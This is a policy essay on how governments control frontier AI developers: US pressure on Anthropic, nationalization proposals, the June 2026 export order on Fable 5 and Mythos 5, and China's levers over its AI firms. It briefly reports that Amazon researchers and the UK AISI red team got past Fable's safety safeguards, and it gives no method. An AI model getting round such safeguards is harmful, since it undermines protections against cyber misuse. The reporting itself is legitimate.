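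Competition among developers makes government pressure more effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two restrictions as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them and going without the best models.

### Shares in the developers

The Trump administration bought a stake in Intel in August 2025 for about $8.9 billion, using money the government had already awarded the company. The administration did not take a board seat. In The Cairo Review, Triolo calls the purchase an interesting precedent for AI.

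Intel, though, was struggling and wanted the money, whereas the leading AI developers have plenty of private investors. Stakes in them would also be expensive. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would cost $50 billion, more than five times what the government put into Intel.

President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading developers in early June 2026. Besides Sam Altman's 5% plan, there were proposals around that time for the government to seize shares for a sovereign wealth fund, or to take part of the companies' revenue and pay it to taxpayers. Triolo still described public ownership as an apparent proposal that summer. The commitments that news outlets reported from the September accord between Trump and six technology companies included no shares.

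### The case for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose full public ownership of the two companies, but only if they fail financially. They argue that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-weight competitors give away similar ones. The companies might therefore collapse even though millions of people find their products useful.

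In that case, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over both companies. Public laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders expect the resulting models to be more open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. They also expect the country to waste less electricity on rival companies training nearly identical systems.

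The companies have not failed so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most ever raised in a stock market listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is evidence against the prediction in jhallard's essay that a public fight with the government would scare off a developer's investors, although the shares lost much of their first-day gain by the next morning.

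Public ownership would also remove a check on the government. If Anthropic had been a federal agency in February, its director could not have resisted the president for long. Schneier and Sanders trust Congress to provide oversight, but Congress has not settled the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons that started the dispute.

### What a takeover would cost

The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Estimates of Anthropic's value at its listing ranged from about $1.27 trillion to almost $2 trillion. Even the lowest is more than six times the federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at roughly $200 billion. A president would also need Congress to authorize a takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without legal authority, even during the Korean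 War.

A market crash would lower the price of buying an AI company, but its staff could still leave. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil service salaries and let those who objected go elsewhere, which is the weakest part of their plan. According to jhallard, a few specialists can make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. Many are already rich, some chose their employer for moral reasons, and California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

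Much of what an AI company's researchers know is not written down. They learn from experience which failed experiments are worth investigating and which settings to try in a training run that costs millions of dollars. A government that seized only the weights could keep using the current model, but competitors' models might overtake it within months. Meta hired leading researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with very large pay packages and had still not caught up with its main American rivals when jhallard wrote.

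jhallard imagines a developer that the government forces to retrain its model. Three or four important researchers leave, the remaining teams reorganise, customers drift away, and the state ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. The story is a thought experiment, and it may underestimate how many researchers would stay in a real national emergency, out of patriotism or because every other developer had come under the same controls. It works better as an argument against taking over one company while its competitors stay private.

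### Four events that could bring a takeover closer

Triolo, in The Cairo Review, thinks that the United States is not close to a formal takeover. He lists four events that could change this. The first is a model that almost everyone recognises as dangerous, and he regards Anthropic's Mythos as an early case. The government responded to Mythos with reviews and restrictions on access, but left Anthropic privately owned.

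Officials might also lose track of what developers are doing, because developers can decline to take part in the June review process.

The third event is military dependence. If commanders come to rely on a model for cyber operations or for warning of an attack, the state will want guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after contract talks collapsed. But it responded to this dependence by turning to other suppliers, and it has less reason to take over any one company while it can switch between several.

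The last is a geopolitical shock, such as the discovery that a rival had combined frontier models with its military systems in a way that threatened the American advantage. Such a shock could quickly outweigh the cost and legal difficulties. Some politicians are already preparing for something similar. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with AI far beyond human ability.

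### What a dependent company can no longer promise

A company can make a credible promise to a foreign partner only if it can afford to refuse its own government. Suppose a developer promises a foreign research institute not to supply a model for autonomous weapons until their joint tests show that the model is reliable. Anthropic could have kept that promise in February 2026, because it was willing to lose the Pentagon's business and had enough other customers to survive. A developer that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have had to accept the "all lawful uses" clause, after which it could no longer have guaranteed the promise.

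Such a developer could also say less about its own models. If it discovered a dangerous flaw during classified work, it might need official permission to warn the institute. The institute would know this, so it could no longer take the developer's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A government shareholding might damage a company's reputation abroad more than its legal independence. Foreign partners might assume that whatever they told the company would reach Washington, even if the government had no seat on its board. Triolo expects Beijing to treat every tie between an American developer and the US government as evidence of a containment policy, so Chinese researchers would have particular reason to share less.

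The company's engineers could still explain to foreign partners how a test worked or why a safeguard had failed, but they would have to check with an official before agreeing to anything.

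## Can a government decide which foreigners may use a model?

The US government did so for 18 days in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. It is still unclear whether the order was legal, because the customer who challenged it in court dropped the case after getting access back.

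### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

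Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, relays the administration's account from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export law when the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

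Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered the company's own staff, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could have helped to train Fable and then been unable to use it.

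Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but it can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. These presumably included Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Glasswing partners had used since April, so organisations that already had it could keep using it. But the European Union, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

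### Who got access back first

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees (letter quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 organisations, all American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick could change it at any time.

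Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed blocked. Commerce could list the users of Mythos 5 by name, whereas anyone could open an account to use Fable. The second letter also made access depend more on a person's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but a British engineer at a British bank could not.

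On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI found even the old safeguards strong, it is hard to see why the models were too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June.

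Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside official testers, provide computing power for their research, and report serious bypasses quickly. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter that ended the controls. In it, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's testing work with the government had been voluntary, but now the company risked another shutdown if it stopped.

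Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 because Anthropic, though it no longer needed a licence, was coordinating with the government over which of them could have it. The government did not need an export order to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6 either. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full launch at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners.

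### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian goods and technologies need an export licence. It normally does this by publishing rules, often after asking for comments. But BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular item, effective immediately, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

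The June letter rested on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

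The second provision is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including Norwegian nurses. The law firm knows of no precedent for applying it regardless of country. The first provision sets out a procedure, and four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether other models on the market had the same ability.

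Commerce relied on the "deemed export" concept to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows an Indian colleague a controlled design for a jet engine, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the design never leaves the United States. US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) do not count as foreign for this purpose.

But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify, but ordinary users have only remote access and never receive the weights.

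In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In 2016 BIS added that merely being able to access a technology does not amount to a release. In its June letter, Commerce treated access to the models as an export anyway.

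Commerce could defend this in two ways. One is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers give away the technology, perhaps access amounts to a release. But the regulations reach the opposite result in a similar case. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

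The better argument concerns the model's answers. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user has received information that export law may control. But this would justify restricting only dangerous answers, and most people were not asking Fable for such code. Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

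### A test team with three passports

A hypothetical small American nonprofit tests models for dangerous abilities. An American researcher and an Indian researcher on a temporary visa work in its California office, and a British colleague works from London. All three want to test Fable 5 in the week after the letter.

The table applies the letter's reported terms to what they might do. BIS could have disagreed with some of the answers, and a court might have ruled that access is not an export.

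| What the team does | Would Anthropic need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The American tests Fable from California | No | No foreign person or place is involved |
| The Indian researcher runs the same test at the next desk | Yes | Commerce treats access as a release to a foreign national |
| The British researcher runs it from London | Yes | The user is a foreign national abroad |
| The American runs it on a trip to London | Probably | The letter also covered sending the models out of the country |
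| The British researcher uses a shared tool that passes questions to Fable | Yes | Indirect use is still use |
| The American shows the others Fable's answers | Probably not | The letter named the models, not each answer, though other rules might cover a dangerous one |
| All three write new test questions | No | Nobody uses the model |
| All three test the older Opus 4.8 | No | The letter did not cover it |

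Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for shared internal software that sent requests to the models automatically, because foreign staff might be using a covered model without knowing it.

If the Indian researcher had held a green card, she could have run the test without a licence, even though her knowledge, loyalties and questions would have been the same. The 26 June exemption would have helped the team only if their employer was on the list and they were using Mythos 5. It applied to employees, so a visiting academic or a contractor might still have needed a licence.

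The team could have tried having the American run the tests and the others read the results. This might work for a fixed list of questions, but it works badly when the aim is to get past a safeguard, because the tester has to see each answer before deciding what to try next. In any case, the worldwide shutdown stopped the American from using Fable too.

Something similar happened to the testers at AISI, the British institute, who had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch. On launch day, the head of AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) announced that he and a colleague had got past some of the safeguards within hours. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who pointed out that AISI could not help Anthropic fix the model's weaknesses while the ban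 lasted. The ban came months before the separate autumn dispute over British access. Rozenshtein had the same worry about Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the best people to repair the safeguards.

### The government's security case

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. The fear has some support from Anthropic itself, which says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable uses the same underlying model, so if its safeguards failed badly, anyone with an account might gain abilities that Anthropic meant for a few trusted partners.

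A government that believed this was happening could hardly spend months collecting public comments. It would also have a reason to consider more than a user's location, since a foreign agent can work from inside the United States.

The public evidence about this bypass is much less alarming. Anthropic tested several other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. In the single case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in these results because it wanted its product back. But Lutnick's letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, so outsiders have no official evidence to weigh against Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence could get anything the order withheld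 from a Chinese model.

Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government did not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It may have thought Fable uniquely dangerous, or it may have been angrier with Anthropic than with its competitors because Anthropic had spent the spring fighting the Pentagon in court.

### What the critics wanted instead

More than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and handle AI risks through an open and scientific process, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. People who use these models to repair software lost access along with any attackers, who could still turn to other models.

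Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, worries that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves governments less prepared for a crisis that crosses borders, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, because they would have less evidence about the models and less practice working together. It also doubts that restrictions around the time of release slow development. The order of 12 June did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, though it would have made the work harder for foreign staff who needed Fable or Mythos.

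Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that governments have legitimate security reasons to control access, but she objects to how Washington did it. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in published law. In the United States, each company negotiates privately with officials, and a company that has just been blacklisted has little power to refuse their demands. Hurel thinks foreign governments will respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

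She proposes shared, published standards for who gets access and when. She admits that standards bodies are slow, and published criteria would not have settled what Lutnick should do that Friday. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government lacks proportionate remedies. One such remedy might have been to order Anthropic to block one type of request while it improved the safeguards. This was probably feasible, since the company built the new classifier in under three weeks, although Sacks would say that Anthropic had already declined to fix the problem voluntarily.

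### The lawsuit and the missing law

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable and employed developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no existing export category covered models that run in the cloud. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects.

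Legion dropped the suit after its access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning or evidence. No court has ruled on that question. A future order that ended within weeks could be just as hard to challenge.

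Congress could settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. The bill helps Legion's argument more than the government's, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power that BIS already had. Even if the bill became law, Commerce might still have to show that a model running on Anthropic's computers is an item that export law covers.

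The Senate has had its own version of the measure since December 2025. In June a coalition organised by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged Congress to put it in the annual defence bill. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the export bills likely to go into the Senate's defence bill, but this measure was not among them. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), published on 17 November, named three export bills under negotiation and also did not include it. The measure had still not become law in mid-November, and it will lapse with this Congress unless the Senate acts first.

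On 19 November, without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, BIS put into force a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. BIS had once supported the Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law to restrict remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

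The November rule covers chips rather than the use of a finished model, and whether it applies depends mainly on where a customer or its parent company is based. The imaginary nonprofit would not need a licence under this rule to keep its Indian and British researchers or to hire a Chinese one. BIS also published this rule and gave the public 60 days to comment.

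## How does the Chinese state direct its AI developers?

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, which the government directs without owning. Officials decide which models developers may offer the Chinese public, who may buy a developer, and whether some of its staff may travel abroad. They also influence which chips developers use. They have used these powers most firmly to stop companies, people and sensitive technology from leaving the country, but so far they have let developers sell access to foreigners and publish model weights. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that Beijing has less need than Washington to seize a developer because it already has so many other ways to influence one.

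### Registration at home and for export

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. The assessment deals largely with the model's output, including on politics, and officials can use it to keep a service off the Chinese market.

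A second kind of registration began on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The official notice, carried in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately. Companies must report the recipient, destination country, purpose and price. The duty covers selling a technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that puts its owner under foreign control.

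The thresholds for large models come from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, as reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The controls would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or rank among the ten most capable in the world. The third test will be hard to apply because rankings differ between benchmarks and change every few weeks. Models of any size trained on "important data" would need a licence, and companies could not export those trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law.

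A commerce ministry spokesperson explained that a transaction counts as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The American order of June 2026, by contrast, treated any foreigner's use of two Anthropic models as an export.

| What happens | US order of 12 June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026, for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
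| A foreigner abroad uses the model through an app or programming interface | Licence needed | Not an export |
| A foreign company runs a copy on its own servers | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign employee uses the model at the developer's home office | Licence needed until 26 June | Apparently not covered, since nothing leaves the country |
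| The developer publishes the weights | Not at issue, since both models were closed | Automatic licence |

The last row is odd because a developer would have to apply for a licence to sell a copy of a restricted model to one foreign bank, and might not get it, but would get a licence automatically if it gave the same model away to everyone. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, which has won Chinese developers many of their foreign users.

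According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and received the right to publish their technology and license it abroad. Neither company replied to Reuters. If the account is right, registration was a formality for two of the country's best-known developers, though the ministry now knows more about their foreign customers.

Officials had considered stricter controls. In July, unnamed sources described meetings between the authorities and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks also covered unreleased models. The October draft did not restrict ordinary remote access. Two lawyers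 who took part in the consultations said that the ministries had changed some of the AI controls after the first draft and accepted many of the companies' objections. They were speaking to a state-affiliated account, which had a reason to make the process sound generous. Still, the draft is milder than the limits the July sources described, so the companies probably had some influence.

### Reviews of data and ownership

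Data and cybersecurity rules let officials inspect how a developer handles its users' information. In September 2026 the internet regulator was reportedly examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The claim comes from InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Gizmodo report, and is best treated as unconfirmed. Such an investigation would be fairly ordinary, since a European privacy regulator would probably also want to know if a local chatbot were sending its users' questions to a company abroad.

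The Manus case is much better documented. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, Chinese authorities investigated the purchase, reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country, and demanded that Meta undo the deal. Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

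Chinese officials could decide who bought Manus even though the state owned none of it and its headquarters were outside China. Other Chinese founders who hoped to move abroad and then sell to an American company now know that this may not work.

### Chips, computing power and money

A government that controls computing power can decide how quickly a developer trains its next model. According to Triolo, China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchasing of computing services, leasing of computing capacity, and a national system to monitor and dispatch that capacity. Dispatching means sending a job to wherever machines are free. In a shortage, the system's operators could choose whose training run went first, though Triolo gives no example of this.

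Officials also seem to influence which chips companies buy. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". Trump isn't a neutral source, because his government takes a share of the proceeds from some of these sales. Chinese chipmakers held 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls would have raised that share even if Beijing had done nothing.

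Many developers have got around the shortage by renting computers abroad. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its processors. The American rule that took effect on 19 November makes this renting harder. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its foreign computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next large model, expected in November, was already late.

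Executives at Tencent and Alibaba now expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The American rule is meant to slow these companies down, but it may therefore also make them more dependent on computers that Beijing can reach.

State money gives officials a say in where data centres go and sometimes makes the state a shareholder in developers. The commission that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing. Local governments invest too, and funds owned by the city of Hangzhou put money into Zhipu in March 2025. But developers can also raise large sums privately. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, neither of which is a state company.

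### State customers, national plans and informal guidance

China's state-owned companies run much of its electricity, banking and telecommunications, so officials who influence their purchases can give a developer an enormous customer or deny it one. These officials can also require models to meet particular standards or work with particular chips. Triolo describes the commission that supervises state companies using them to build up groups of AI suppliers and support open-source projects. His examples are programmes rather than individual contracts, so it is hard to tell how often officials, rather than managers looking for a good product, have chosen the model.

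AI Plus is China's national plan for using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan's main guidelines in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Plans like this set spending priorities for local officials and state companies, and developers pursue that money. They don't specify how a developer should train its next model. Triolo takes AI Plus as evidence that Beijing wants AI throughout the economy rather than inside a closed weapons programme.

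The government and the Communist Party can also guide AI developers without publishing a rule, by telling executives what they would prefer. In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal technical secrets, or that the United States might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The warning was not an official ban, but executives whose companies need licences, electricity and state customers have reason to follow it.

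### How well sourced are the travel limits?

According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, by May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now needed approval before any foreign trip. Officials were choosing whom to restrict based on importance to the country as well as seniority. In September, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, 2026) reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

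Many outlets have published this story, but most are repeating Bloomberg. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions on either occasion, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment on the May report. Nobody has published the list of names or an order creating it. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the limits covered, or whether they applied to every listed person's family. The reports are plausible because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, and because Bloomberg published new details four months later. The reports do not support the claim that Chinese AI researchers in general cannot leave the country.

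The evidence for confiscated passports is weaker. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers at private companies handing their passports to their employers, citing Bloomberg. But Bloomberg's article, as The Straits Times printed it, describes state-owned companies holding their senior executives' passports.

A separate, public regulation governs leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang signed it, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. The authorities can stop a citizen from leaving if they find that the person broke the rules on technology exports or imports and endangered industrial or technological security. They can also bar someone who endangers national security through illegal activity abroad from leaving again for six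 months to three years after returning. According to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), the authorities need not tell the person about a ban if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of one at the airport.

China's immigration authority says in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that normal travel can continue, and for most people it probably will. But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that Chinese officials define national security very broadly. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC reads one article of the regulation as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might endanger national security, whether or not they have broken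 a particular export law. CISTEC gives the Manus case as an example of what officials were already doing before the regulation existed.

The regulation lets officials ban individuals from leaving the country, mainly over illegal conduct. It does not confirm Bloomberg's reports, which described a standing duty to ask permission to leave that applies even to people who have done nothing wrong.

### Are the developers nationalized in all but name?

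Triolo reports that American analysts often think the Chinese state directs its AI developers, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Chinese officials undid the sale of a company that had already left the country. They can keep a developer's product off the domestic market and stop its chief scientist from leaving the country. A Chinese developer would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to defy the military in public and then win in court.

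But the description fits badly once custody, release, access and the final say are considered separately. Chinese developers hold their own weights, decide when to publish a model abroad, and choose their foreign customers for remote access. Under the October draft, they would get an automatic licence to publish abroad. On these questions they had more freedom in October than Anthropic had in late June, when it needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve a bank in London.

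Open-weight releases are especially hard to reconcile with nationalization, because anyone can download them, including the Pentagon. A government that treated these models as state property would be unlikely to offer automatic permission to give them away. China could withdraw its offer, since the commerce ministry plans to keep revising the list, but that would affect only later models.

Beijing also depends on these companies. Triolo describes a paradox of control, in which the state can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but can't compel anyone to build a leading model. Good engineers want interesting work, high pay and contact with researchers elsewhere. China may already be losing some of them because of the travel limits, which give young engineers with ambitions abroad a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher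 at the University of New South Wales, credits China with bringing a lot of talent home in recent years, but jokes that their returns may turn out to be "one way journeys".

Triolo adds that there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies use Claude and other American models in classified work. This argument should carry less weight than his others, because Chinese military contracts are far harder for outsiders to see than American ones.

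China's AI companies are best described as private businesses that may not leave the country. They compete with one another, raise their own money and sell to the world, but the state has the final say over their ownership, their most valuable staff and anything it considers a security matter. This control is close to nationalization for a founder trying to sell to Meta, but it leaves engineers largely free to decide what to train next.

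### When Beijing might go further

Triolo gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. They include a serious incident and a developer becoming indispensable and then resisting guidance, especially on military or security work. For Beijing, a serious incident could be a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or politically sensitive information spreading beyond its control. The conditions also include a war or an acute crisis over Taiwan, and sanctions that threaten China's access to computing power.

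The fourth condition, which he considers perhaps the most important, is evidence that an American or allied developer has crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. Something like this has begun to happen. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. The government's known response was to draft export controls and restrict travel, which suggests that a single alarming American model isn't enough.

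The last condition is that Beijing loses control of computing power, for example because developers rely on foreign data centres or investors in ways it finds unacceptable. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on foreign data centres, but the American rule of November is pushing them back towards China, which may solve this problem.

Even if one of these conditions arose, Triolo expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over who gets computing power, partnerships with state companies and direct instructions. They would take formal ownership only if these measures failed, or if one company had become both essential and unmanageable. Foreigners might not notice much at first, because the company would keep its name and shareholders, but its staff might stop answering their technical questions.

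Triolo also thinks Beijing could do damage without a takeover, by adding controls until talented people give up on ambitious work. This would be harder to spot, because no single rule would mark when it happened.

### Who can speak for China on AI safety?

China divides authority over AI among several bodies, and no single one can test models, negotiate with foreign governments and also make companies comply. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy, including China's proposals for international AI rules. The internet regulator controls which services reach the Chinese public, and the commerce ministry controls technology exports. A foreign government that wants a binding commitment has to deal with officials from bodies like these, as the United States does in its dialogue with China.

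The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a government department with its own large testing staff. Foreign institutes can send it invitations, and its members include scientists whom officials listen to. But it has no known power to make DeepSeek hand over an unreleased model or delay a launch, so it can discuss a joint test but may not be able to guarantee that it happens.

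Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably a better partner for the technical work. It is a state-backed institute that trains models and studies their risks. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Its researchers can compare methods with foreign testers in detail. State backing may make official approval easier to get, but the laboratory can't speak for private developers.

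The companies know their own models best and hold the weights. Some of their employees helped write the Singapore research agenda, so officials do not keep them out of every international discussion. People in the industry face limits on what they can say, even to a domestic audience. In November, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, posted an essay about Chinese models facing their "darkest hour". It circulated widely among industry insiders before someone took it down.

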